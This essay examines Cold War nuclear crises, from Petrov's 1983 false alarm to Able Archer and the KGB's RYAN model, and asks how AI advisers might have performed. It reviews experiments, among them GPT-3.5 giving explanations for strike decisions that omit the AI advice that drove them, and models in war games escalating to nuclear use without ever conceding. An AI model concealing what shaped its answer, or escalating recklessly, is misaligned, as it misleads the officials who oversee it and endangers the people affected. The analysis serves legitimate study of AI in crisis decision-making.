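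He argues that the Navy followed its own routines and interests when Kennedy wanted caution. It chased three submarines that had already turned back towards the Atlantic, and Kennedy probably did not know that the aircraft hunting them carried live torpedoes. Kennedy also wanted the blockade line closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time. The Navy kept it 500 miles out until 29 October, although its chief had accepted on 20 October that Cuban aircraft posed little threat beyond 180 miles. Historians disagree about whether the Navy's chief openly resisted Kennedy's request.

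Berkoff bases his imagined AI on a US Air Force advisory board's forecast of future software and on what he heard at an AI conference in 1997. Besides searching records and simulating the opponent, his assistant would monitor events and recall the reasons for earlier decisions. It would aim for an "80% solution" and leave the rest to human judgement. He wants a bipartisan committee to agree on the assistant's assumptions and keep them open to inspection. He also worries that leaders who receive only a recommendation will miss what they would have learned by working through the problem.

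He thinks this assistant would have helped at all three levels, and he writes in his abstract that the results "substantiate the value of AI". The results are only an argument for that value, because he gave his imagined assistant the abilities that the people in his cases lacked. An assistant defined as good at spotting neglected questions will spot the ones ExComm neglected. He calls the two crises strong tests of his hypotheses, but a real test would need a system that could fail to help.

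The argument is more convincing for some failures than for others. ExComm already had both estimates of when the missiles would be ready, so even simple software could have pointed out that they conflicted. It could also have noted that McNamara's question about local commanders was unanswered, but it could not have supplied the answer, because the rules were in secret Soviet orders. Berkoff sometimes blurs the difference between noticing the question and being able to answer it. He suggests that ExComm would have found the answer if it had pursued the matter, and he supports his criticism with facts about the warheads that emerged decades later.

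Organisations are a harder problem for his proposal. By his own account they withhold information to protect their interests, so the Navy could have kept its plans from an AI as easily as from McNamara. Kissinger could have done the same in October 1973. To judge Brezhnev's letter fairly, an assistant would have needed to be told that Kissinger had given Israel room to move after the ceasefire, which made Brezhnev's anger easier to understand. Kissinger had also cabled the Israeli ambassador, through a restricted channel, that Washington would understand if Israel needed more time. An assistant serving the crisis group would have had this information only if Kissinger had chosen to share it.

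## September 1983: Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more. The Soviet duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. His problem was narrower than Kennedy's or Kissinger's because it depended on a single probability, that the attack was real, so his reasoning can be written as a short calculation.

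### What the system reported

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives the fullest account of the night. The computer processed signals from Oko, a group of satellites that watched American missile fields for the hot gases of a launch. The system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. It graded its alarms by the number of missiles, from a single target to a massive launch, and the later detections raised the grade to "missile attack". According to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), Petrov recalled that the alert came with the highest level of confidence. A siren sounded and a large red screen flashed the word "launch".

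*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a likely cause. The satellite on watch was almost 32,000 kilometres up, and a line from it through the main American missile field, in Montana, would have pointed at the sun. The Soviets had chosen this shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, high clouds could reflect sunlight straight into the sensor. As different clouds reflected the light, the computer counted more launches.

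Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits the Soviet investigation, which reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle.

### What Petrov could decide

Petrov had no authority to decide whether to launch Soviet missiles, although he makes that decision in some popular versions of the story. His centre checked satellite warnings and passed them to the headquarters of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, which in turn reported to the General Staff. Only the General Staff could begin the procedure for retaliation.

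Petrov could not have hidden the alarm, because the computer appears to have sent it automatically to the General Staff. He added his own assessment by telephoning headquarters to report a malfunction, so accounts that say he did not report the alarm probably mean that he did not confirm an attack.

Writers disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain, and Petrov said that "nobody would have said a word against" such a report. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) repeats this view. Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the country's leaders had issued a preliminary command. Even then, the General Staff would have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions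 on Soviet territory. Soviet planners had designed their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so they did not need to launch on a warning alone.

Podvig's account is more convincing because it explains how the command system worked and fits other incidents. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting official without telling his superiors. The program simulated a Chinese missile attack and set off an alarm that reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody started the retaliation procedure.

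But Podvig also says that almost no documents on Soviet incidents are available, so historians depend on memoirs and interviews. Written procedures cannot show how frightened leaders would have behaved, and Soviet leaders did fear an American attack that autumn. If the alarm had been confirmed, they might have issued the preliminary command, which would have left their forces closer to launching.

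An AI adviser in Petrov's place would have had to estimate how likely the warning was to be true. Deciding whether to retaliate was the job of people several levels above him.

### The reasons he gave

The account of Petrov's reasoning rests almost entirely on interviews he gave years later. His best-known reason is the small size of the apparent attack. He told the journalist David Hoffman that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles", according to Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022). Five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union and would have invited a devastating reply.

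Petrov also distrusted the warning system, Oko, which he knew unusually well. He had helped to design and install the command centre, according to TIME. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs and also worked regular 12-hour shifts in the bunker. The Soviets had put Oko into service before it was fully ready.

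Washington Monthly adds that Soviet radar detected no missiles, but this was evidence of a false alarm only after the time when real missiles should have come over the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars could give at most 15 minutes' warning and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. For roughly the first quarter of an hour, the radars would therefore have detected nothing even in a real attack.

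Podvig describes a check that could have helped sooner. Besides the computer's warning, the crew could look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and the picture did not confirm a launch. They also tested the equipment and software and found no fault, which was a small reason to believe the alarm.

Petrov was still uncertain. He told the Associated Press that he was "only 50/50", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). His reasons may seem clearer in the interviews than they were that night, because by then he knew he had been right and had told the story many times.

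### Revising a probability after an alarm

Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. For a missile alarm it is:

P(attack given alarm) = P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

P(attack) is the prior, the probability of an attack before anyone hears the alarm. P(alarm) is the probability of any alarm, true or false. The numbers below are invented, and each probability is for a single shift in the bunker.

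Suppose the system detects a real attack 95 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 shifts without an attack. If the prior probability of an attack is one in a million per shift, a million shifts would produce, on average, 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 0.95 / 100.95, or about 0.9 per cent. Although the system rarely raises a false alarm, nearly all its alarms are false because real attacks are so much rarer.

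If relations were so bad that the prior chance of an attack on any given shift was one in a thousand, a million shifts would include 1,000 attacks, with 950 true alarms and still about 100 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real would rise to 950 / 1,050, or about 90 per cent.

So far the calculation has ignored how many missiles the system reported. Suppose a salvo that small is 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. The 950 true alarms then count as only 950 / 50 = 19, and the chance of an attack falls to 19 / 119, or about 16 per cent.

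| Chance of attack before the alarm | After the alarm | After allowing for the small salvo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 16% |

Two advisers looking at the same screen could therefore give opposite advice. One might start from a lower prior probability of attack, or might ask whether a real first strike would use only five missiles. The computer's detection and false-alarm rates would not settle their disagreement, because neither rate changes from row to row.

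The factor of 50 reflects a judgement about American intentions. An officer who thought the Americans might fire a few missiles at the Soviet leadership would choose a smaller factor, and a factor of 5 raises the 16 per cent to 66 per cent.

The false-alarm rate matters just as much, and 1 in 10,000 is probably too low for a new system. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), NORAD, the American command that assessed missile warnings, told Senate investigators that its computers and communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, or about one 12-hour shift in 300. With that rate and a prior of one in a thousand, an alarm would mean only a 22 per cent chance of attack, even before accounting for the size of the salvo. Petrov's doubts about Oko could thus have given him about as much reason to distrust the alarm as his argument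 about the five missiles.

A carelessly written program could also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose it starts from a prior of one in a million and treats the second reported launch as an independent alarm, with the same error rates as the first. Its estimate of the chance of attack jumps from 0.9 per cent after the first report to about 99 per cent after the second. But the reported launches probably all came from the same alignment of sun, clouds and satellite. If sunlight had caused the first false report, a second one a few minutes later was not very surprising.

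Leaders need more than a correct probability of attack to decide what to do. A government that expected to lose its missiles unless it fired them at once might act on a 16 per cent chance of nuclear attack. For a government whose forces could survive the first explosions, waiting for proof is much less dangerous. The Soviet plan to ride out an attack may therefore have protected the world that night as much as Petrov's reasoning did.

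### People and language models with a misleading AI

Petrov rejected a computer warning that was reported with high confidence. An undergraduate thesis tested whether other people would also reject confident advice from an AI. The student gave 113 people five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators that a reader could interpret, such as a sudden silence in enemy communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

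One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained for military work, but the student controlled its contents. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments broadly matched these outcomes for one of the assisted groups, but for the other the AI made one obvious mistake, rating a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

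In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people whose AI had been reliable so far, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen their AI fail.

The student then ran the experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, testing each model ten times in each of the three conditions. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of its ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation described the indicators themselves as high-risk and did not mention the AI's advice, so an official reading it would not learn what had changed the model's answer.

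The student interprets these results as automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's advice. That is a fair reading, because the AI based its assessment on the same 25 indicators and added no new facts. But some trust in an adviser that has been right four times is reasonable. The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, so people might have followed a general just as readily.

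The study was also small. Its percentages are consistent with 11 of 35 people launching in one group and 3 of 34 in the other, a difference of eight launches. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and their average age was 27. The study tested the misleading advice in only one crisis. The student did not vary the language models' prompts, and both models are now several generations old. Unlike Petrov, participants could order a strike.

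The most useful result is probably that people who had watched the AI make one bad mistake launched about as rarely as people who had no AI. This fits Podvig's account of Soviet operators, who had seen many malfunctions and tended to suspect the equipment first. It also suggests that better warning systems have a drawback, because an operator who has worked for years with one that never fails will have less reason to question it when it does. The student recommends showing operators simulated failures during training, which might help, but too many could teach them to dismiss a real attack.

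Newer work tests more capable models on broader questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates leading models in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. Nazir and Imtiaz cite Payne's simulated crises as proof that AI systems do not observe the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and contrast the models with Petrov. The comparison is weak because Petrov was judging whether a warning was true, while Payne's models were choosing how to fight. Repeating the student's design with current models would test a decision closer to Petrov's.

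### Could a machine have reached Petrov's conclusion?

In his Brookings essay, O'Hanlon predicts that a centre run by AI would probably have misread the five missiles, as the computer in the bunker did. Oko's designers were proud that a computer rather than a person assessed the signals, and they had built it to raise the level of alarm as the number of launches grew. Petrov concluded from the same count that the alarm was false, because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles.

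A computer could have made that comparison in a fraction of a second if a programmer had told it how large a real attack would probably be. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a proposal called "default-to-delay", in which a warning system slows down when it receives unusual inputs instead of speeding up the alert. They see this as a way to build Petrov's caution into the equipment.

So a machine could have been right, but this doesn't show that a Soviet machine would have been. Somebody had to think of the comparison before the alarm, and Oko's designers apparently had not. Specifying the right rule is much easier now that we know which mistake the system made. Petrov could use what he knew about American strategy and Oko's weaknesses, which nobody had put into the program. A modern language model would have some of that general knowledge, but it has also been trained on accounts of Petrov, so its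 answer in a replay of this night would prove little.

Petrov may not be a typical human to compare an AI with. He later said that his colleagues, whose training was purely military, would have reported an attack if they had been on duty. American officers did worse with better information on 3 June 1980, when a faulty 47-cent computer chip caused a screen at Strategic Air Command to show two missiles coming from submarines and then, 18 seconds later, 200. NORAD's sensors had detected nothing, and the officers could see data from some of the satellites and radars. They still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, and the alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later the same fault appeared and the crews started their engines again.

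Petrov's argument that a real first strike would involve more than a few missiles would not have helped the American officers. Their screen at one point showed 2,020 missiles, about as many as a real first strike might have involved. A machine built to treat reports of small attacks as probably false and reports of large ones as probably real would have handled the Soviet alarm well but made the American one worse. An enemy who knew the rule could also exploit it by firing only a few missiles at Moscow.

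A second sensor that fails for different reasons would be a better safeguard, and it wouldn't require anyone to guess how the Americans would start a war. In the earlier invented case, an alarm means a 90 per cent chance of attack. If an independent sensor that would miss a real attack only 5 per cent of the time detects nothing, that chance falls to about 32 per cent.

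## November 1983: Able Archer and the Soviet RYAN computer model

The satellites that misled Petrov's computer could warn of an attack only once missiles were in the air. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, wanted much earlier warning, so it had a programme called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Writers on the other crises have to imagine a data-driven adviser, but the Soviet Union had one in 1983, or was at least building one.

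Under RYAN, agents abroad looked for a list of signs that the West was preparing to attack, and a computer model compared Soviet and American strength. The fullest account of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government released it in October 2015 with many passages blacked out, including some that seem to identify who had described the model.

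### The strength model

According to the advisory board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. Its 40,000 items of data, each with its own weight, covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The board did not know the individual items or their weights.

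The program reduced all this to one number. It fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| Below 40 | The KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

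The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo once a month. The board's report includes a claim, whose source is redacted, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks if its score fell below 40. But the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, or that the Politburo had prepared any plans based on it. The score of 45 dates from after Able Archer, so it cannot explain what Soviet leaders believed in November 1983.

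The board suspected that the leaders took the model seriously because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. A single score would have appealed to them at a time when the balance of power was hard to judge.

### The watch for signs

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He told them that giving warning of an attack was now their highest priority. The unit responsible had until November to write its instructions. It asked for more time, and some officers thought the haste had produced poor instructions.

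In February 1983 the KGB sent a standing order to its stations in NATO countries. The KGB estimated that a strike would follow 7 to 10 days after NATO's preliminary decision to attack. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

*The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, describes a November 1984 East German list of signs that included full car parks at government offices, former presidents arriving in Washington, and officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls. Agents were also to look for blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums that closed to move their collections. The advisory board's examples include movements of gold on Wall Street and of rare paintings.

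Miles, who used East German and Czechoslovak files, argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. Its managers were debating which signs to include and did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told his East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

This is hard to reconcile with a model that had been running since 1979, unless the two accounts describe different things. The KGB could have been scoring national strength for years while it was still working out how a computer should combine reports from agents. Miles's documents are strong evidence that it had not worked out how to combine the reports, but they bear less directly on the strength score.

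### Where the reasoning went wrong

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The model could show that the Americans were pulling ahead, but it could not test whether this made them more likely to attack. Because American power always counted as 100, the Soviet score fell whenever the United States grew faster. For example, if American power rose by a third and Soviet power stayed the same, a score of 60 would drop to 45, even if nobody in Washington had decided to attack.

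The choice of factors made this worse, because they came from a war in which no country had to fear nuclear retaliation. The board thought an accurate model would have shown that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required. Soviet planners had good reason to worry about that. But a quarter is still about 1,500 warheads, and an American president considering a first strike would have had to expect them in return. A comparison of overall strength leaves out this reason not to attack.

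The signs that agents collected had a different weakness, because almost all had innocent explanations. Officials work late over budgets, and former presidents come to Washington for funerals. Suppose each of the 292 signs had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any two weeks for ordinary reasons. Agents would then see about 15 signs every two weeks with no attack on the way, enough to alarm anyone who did not know that this was normal.

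Stations had to report even when they found nothing. These reports could have shown Moscow what an ordinary fortnight looked like, but they were too unreliable. At the London station, none of the political officers working on RYAN believed a surprise attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station still sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, recalled that stations had to pass on alarming information even if they doubted it.

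Those reports reinforced the fears that had led Moscow to ask for them. American agencies may have accidentally added to the problem. The board quotes an FBI finding that double agents had sometimes given the Soviets material on American military programmes that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack.

More computing power would not have corrected any of this. A modern language model given the same premise and reports could have reached the same conclusion and explained it more persuasively.

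### An exercise that resembled an attack

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters from Turkey to England practised releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes. The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) cites a US Air Force report to correct an earlier article that gave the start date as 2 November. The corrected date means that when Soviet air forces suspended most flights on 4 November, they were taking a precaution before the exercise rather than reacting to something they had seen in it.

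NATO had changed the exercise that year to test new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and to move its imaginary forces through every stage of alert instead of starting them at a high one. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The National Security Archive adds that participants mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes" several times. It found that such features matched the signs of an attack that the KGB had told its officers to look for in Britain.

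A good rehearsal for an attack has to look like a real one, so observers cannot distinguish the two from a list of preparations. Soviet planners had a particular reason to worry, because in their own exercises NATO always launched its surprise attack from a large training manoeuvre.

The Soviets needed a sign that would distinguish an attack from an exercise, and they may have had one. According to Miles, a Soviet General Staff officer later said that the military listened every hour to a test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed it would recognise a real order. If so, that signal was more useful than dozens of signs that would appear in both an exercise and an attack.

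### What Perroots knew

The advisory board lists several Soviet measures around the time of the exercise. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft were ready to take off within 30 minutes at any hour. Soviet aircraft also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during earlier Able Archers.

American officers saw only part of this as it happened. They detected higher readiness in some Soviet air force divisions, but the pause in flying did not seem strange because it coincided with the holiday marking the Russian Revolution. The pause had lasted nearly a week before they noticed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on alert in East Germany. They learned the full extent of the alert two weeks after the exercise, and found out about Moscow's orders to its agents much later.

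When Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their alert, he recommended that American forces not raise theirs. The advisory board calls his advice "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". In its view, the officers in charge acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

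That is the board's verdict on the decision, not Perroots's. In January 1989, shortly before retiring as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Perroots wrote to the board and others that he was troubled by how little attention the war scare had received. Miles says that Perroots feared the worst during the exercise. The board's version fits better with how little American officers had seen by then.

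A fair replay would therefore give an AI adviser a short report of higher readiness in some air units during an exercise that the Soviets watched every year. It would also include the fact that earlier exercises had led some Soviet garrisons to raise their readiness. It would leave out the KGB's orders and the board's later list of Soviet measures.

It would also need to treat missing information carefully. The board found that American analysts had apparently assumed that units they knew nothing about had not raised their readiness. A program that recorded every unreported unit as normal would make the same mistake and produce a reassuring overall assessment.

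### Planning for the less likely explanation

In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States, and attributed the talk of war mainly to propaganda. In June, William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent President Ronald Reagan a list of Soviet activities that suggested otherwise. Reagan called them "really scary" and, according to the National Security Archive, wondered whether the Soviets were "scared of us & think we are a threat". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, found this hard to believe because he knew the United States had no intention of attacking.

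The board thought the agencies had been wrong, but it objected mainly to how they had defended one conclusion by explaining away the facts that didn't fit. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation and estimate how likely it was to be correct and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it.

Here is the method applied to Perroots's decision, with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet units are on alert because they fear an attack, and a 1 per cent chance that they are about to launch one. Otherwise the alert is routine. If they are afraid, raising the American alert adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a war. The war counts as a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 20. If they are about to attack, failing to raise the alert counts as a loss of 100.

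- expected loss from raising the alert = 0.20 × 20 = 4
- expected loss from leaving it alone = 0.01 × 100 = 1

The adviser recommends leaving the alert alone, as Perroots did. If it instead shares the agencies' later confidence that the Soviets are not afraid, and sets the chance that they are to zero, raising the alert appears to carry no risk and the adviser recommends it. In this example, the agencies' reassuring conclusion makes the more dangerous response look like a sensible precaution.

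An AI adviser could do this job well, since it can consider several explanations at once without having to defend any of them. But its advice would depend on someone's estimate of how afraid the Soviets were, and historians still disagree about that.

### How frightened Moscow was

When the National Security Archive (2015) published the board's report, it announced that the war scare had been real. *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, published in The Strategist, had already used declassified American documents to describe a world on the edge of nuclear war. O'Hanlon's Brookings essay gives a similar account, in which Soviet leaders readied their own nuclear weapons.

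The board itself was more cautious. It had little doubt that Able Archer worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. But it found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge" and acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never expected an attack under cover of Able Archer or considered striking first. East German officers had described the exercise's script accurately beforehand and noted that it did not reflect how NATO saw the real situation. The Czechoslovak military gave the exercise barely more than a page in its report afterwards. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then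 a Politburo member, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention.

Andropov led the country by then and was seriously ill, so he might have discussed the exercise privately, but his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. His earlier warnings are also uncertain evidence of what he believed. In July 1981, less than two months after telling KGB officers that an American first strike was possible, he told the head of the East German secret police that Washington was "not willing to start a war". He may have exaggerated the threat to make his officers work harder, or been unsure.

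Miles and the board also differ on when the Soviet alert ended. Miles dates this to 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared a hidden nuclear attack would hardly have relaxed then. The board says only that the alert had apparently ended by 11 November, the last day of the exercise. This is consistent with Miles's date, but also with Soviet forces staying ready until the danger had passed.

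Miles's evidence has gaps. The KGB's archives remain closed to most scholars, and files from Prague and East Berlin are an imperfect guide to what Soviet leaders said to one another. Many of his witnesses spoke years later and had reason to deny panicking over an exercise. The Politburo's silence is good evidence against a planned first strike, but weaker evidence about the mood of commanders in East Germany and Poland.

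Even so, he makes the stronger case on the central question, whether the exercise nearly caused a war. The board shows convincingly that some Soviet forces took unusual precautions and that American intelligence was slow to notice them. He and the board can both be right, since commanders can prepare for an attack that their leaders don't expect.

### How the lesson for AI advice changes

If the board is right about Soviet fear, Perroots's restraint may have prevented a dangerous exchange of alerts, though he did not know what was at stake. An adviser in Washington would have been most useful before the exercise, by asking how the new procedures and dummy warheads would look from Moscow. American officials told the board that they could not match their own secret military activity with Soviet reactions to it. A computer could have compared the two records if commanders, who had wide freedom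 in running exercises, had shared their plans.

The board's account of the Soviet side is a warning about machines that make an existing fear look like a measurement. Someone should have asked what evidence would have raised the Soviet score or reduced the number of alarming reports. American promises of peace apparently would not have done either.

If Miles is right, distrust of RYAN partly protected Soviet officials. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, pointed out that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles, and saw no reason to trust Soviet computers more. Markus Wolf, the East German head of foreign intelligence, thought the programme was a waste of time. Officials might be less ready to doubt a system with a better record.

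On this view, Perroots's decision would also matter less, because raising the American alert would have been less likely to frighten anyone into war. An adviser that treated Able Archer as a near-catastrophe would then overestimate the danger of military exercises and might recommend cancelling ones that NATO needed. It could easily learn this error from the published record. Miles traces most of the alarming accounts to Gordievsky's recollections, so a system that treated each book as separate evidence would count the same witness many times.

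## Language models placed in past crises

A language model's advice on the Cuban missile crisis is hard to evaluate because its training text includes how the crisis ended. A fair test would give the model only the information ExComm had on a particular morning in October 1962, ask for advice, and repeat the exercise many times. None of the experiments below does all of this. In most of them the models play governments instead of advising them, and several use invented or very recent crises.

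### Acting out the thirteen days

The simulation by Guo and colleagues comes closest to a replay of 1962, but they built it to automate the design of social simulations, not to test advice. They also tried their method on delivery riders and a market for digital services. Their first instruction to the system was "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis". GPT-4o expanded this into ten candidate scripts, and GPT-5 mini checked them. The winning script described the crisis with 29 numerical factors, including each side's nuclear strength, each leader's hostility and tolerance for risk, and the domestic pressure on him.

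Two agents, one for the United States and one for the Soviet Union, then acted out the thirteen days one day at a time. Each day they observed the situation, reasoned about it and chose an action. The program then estimated the chances of peace, limited conflict, conventional war and nuclear war. The risk of war rose briefly on 19 October and again on 23 and 24 October, when the script introduced new events, but fell over the whole run. The simulation ended in a peaceful but tense settlement.

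GPT-5 mini, which had also supervised the scripts, gave the agents' decisions a score of 72.5 for their resemblance to the real leaders' decisions. A separate program that compares the meaning of texts gave 53.5. The researchers then forced the simulated Kennedy to take a hard line throughout. Small clashes broke out on 23 and 24 October and the run ended in limited conflict, yet the two scores fell only to 66.3 and 50.9. Because the scores changed so little when a peaceful ending became a military clash, they are a poor guide to whether a model has behaved like Kennedy.

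Other runs indicate that the resemblance depended on the system built around the models. The researchers had given the agents specialist knowledge, simulated emotions and adjustable goals. The score dropped from 72.5 to 42.1 when they removed all of this and left only simple identity labels, and to 51.4 when they removed the supervising model. So telling the models which country they were was not enough to make them reproduce the crisis from memory. But the system that raised the score also kept runs close to the historical storyline, so the higher score isn't evidence of good judgement.

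The team also varied five of the factors, which produced 243 combinations. Of these, 172 ended in a tense peace, 22 in a more relaxed one, 30 in local war and 19 in total war. These proportions describe how the simulation responds to its settings, but they are not odds for the real crisis, because nobody knows how likely each combination was in 1962.

An adviser would have had little to do in this simulation because a single agent represents the whole American government. There is no ExComm, so there is no one like McNamara or Taylor whose argument a memo could strengthen.

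### Payne's invented superpowers

In the best-known experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers rather than replay the Cuban missile crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as much as the recorded discussions of ExComm.

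On every turn, a model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, without seeing the other's choice.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw descriptions of the options but not the scores behind them, which ran from −95 to 1,000. Moves at the nuclear levels also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised them one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident was told that the escalation was unintended.

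Payne wrote seven scenarios. In three, a test of an alliance and two contests between a rising and a declining power, the players had no deadline before the 40-turn limit. The other four, about scarce minerals, a feared first strike, the survival of a regime and a military standoff, ended after 12 to 20 turns.

The table gives the highest level each model reached. Each model has 14 entries because a game against itself counts twice. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

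| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side did more than hint at nuclear weapons. At least one side reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat in 76 per cent of the games.

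Commentators have often misreported these figures. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The 95 per cent refers to games, not decisions, and a game counted if either side crossed the nuclear threshold even once in a dozen or more turns. Other accounts confuse nuclear use with signalling, which means hints, alerts and displays. At least one side signalled in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent of them.

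The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high, because it covers every action scored at 450 or more, and two of the options above that line are only threats to destroy cities. Claude defended one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three occasions when a model made a strategic threat although neither side had used a nuclear weapon. Real nuclear use might therefore have occurred in slightly fewer than 20 games, though no fewer than 17. Some of that use may also have been accidental, since an accident could turn a threat into a strike. The rates would still be extremely high by historical standards.

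All-out war was rare. It happened three times, and only once deliberately, when Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower option, once a final warning and once a campaign of tactical strikes, and an accident escalated each to all-out war. A few of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe these two outcomes as GPT-5.2's own choices.

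It is more worrying, for anyone who wants advice from such a system, that no model made a concession at any point in the tournament. Eight of the options were concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest option the models did choose was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which they picked 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Kennedy made concessions while preparing for war, including his promise not to invade Cuba and his private offer about the missiles in Turkey.

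GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical use in one of six games and lost to every other model it played. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Payne suggests that its training, in which people reward a model for harmless answers, had made it reluctant but not unwilling to escalate. That is plausible, but something other than the deadline may have overcome the reluctance, since the scenarios with deadlines were also the ones with an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

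### How close the game is to 1962

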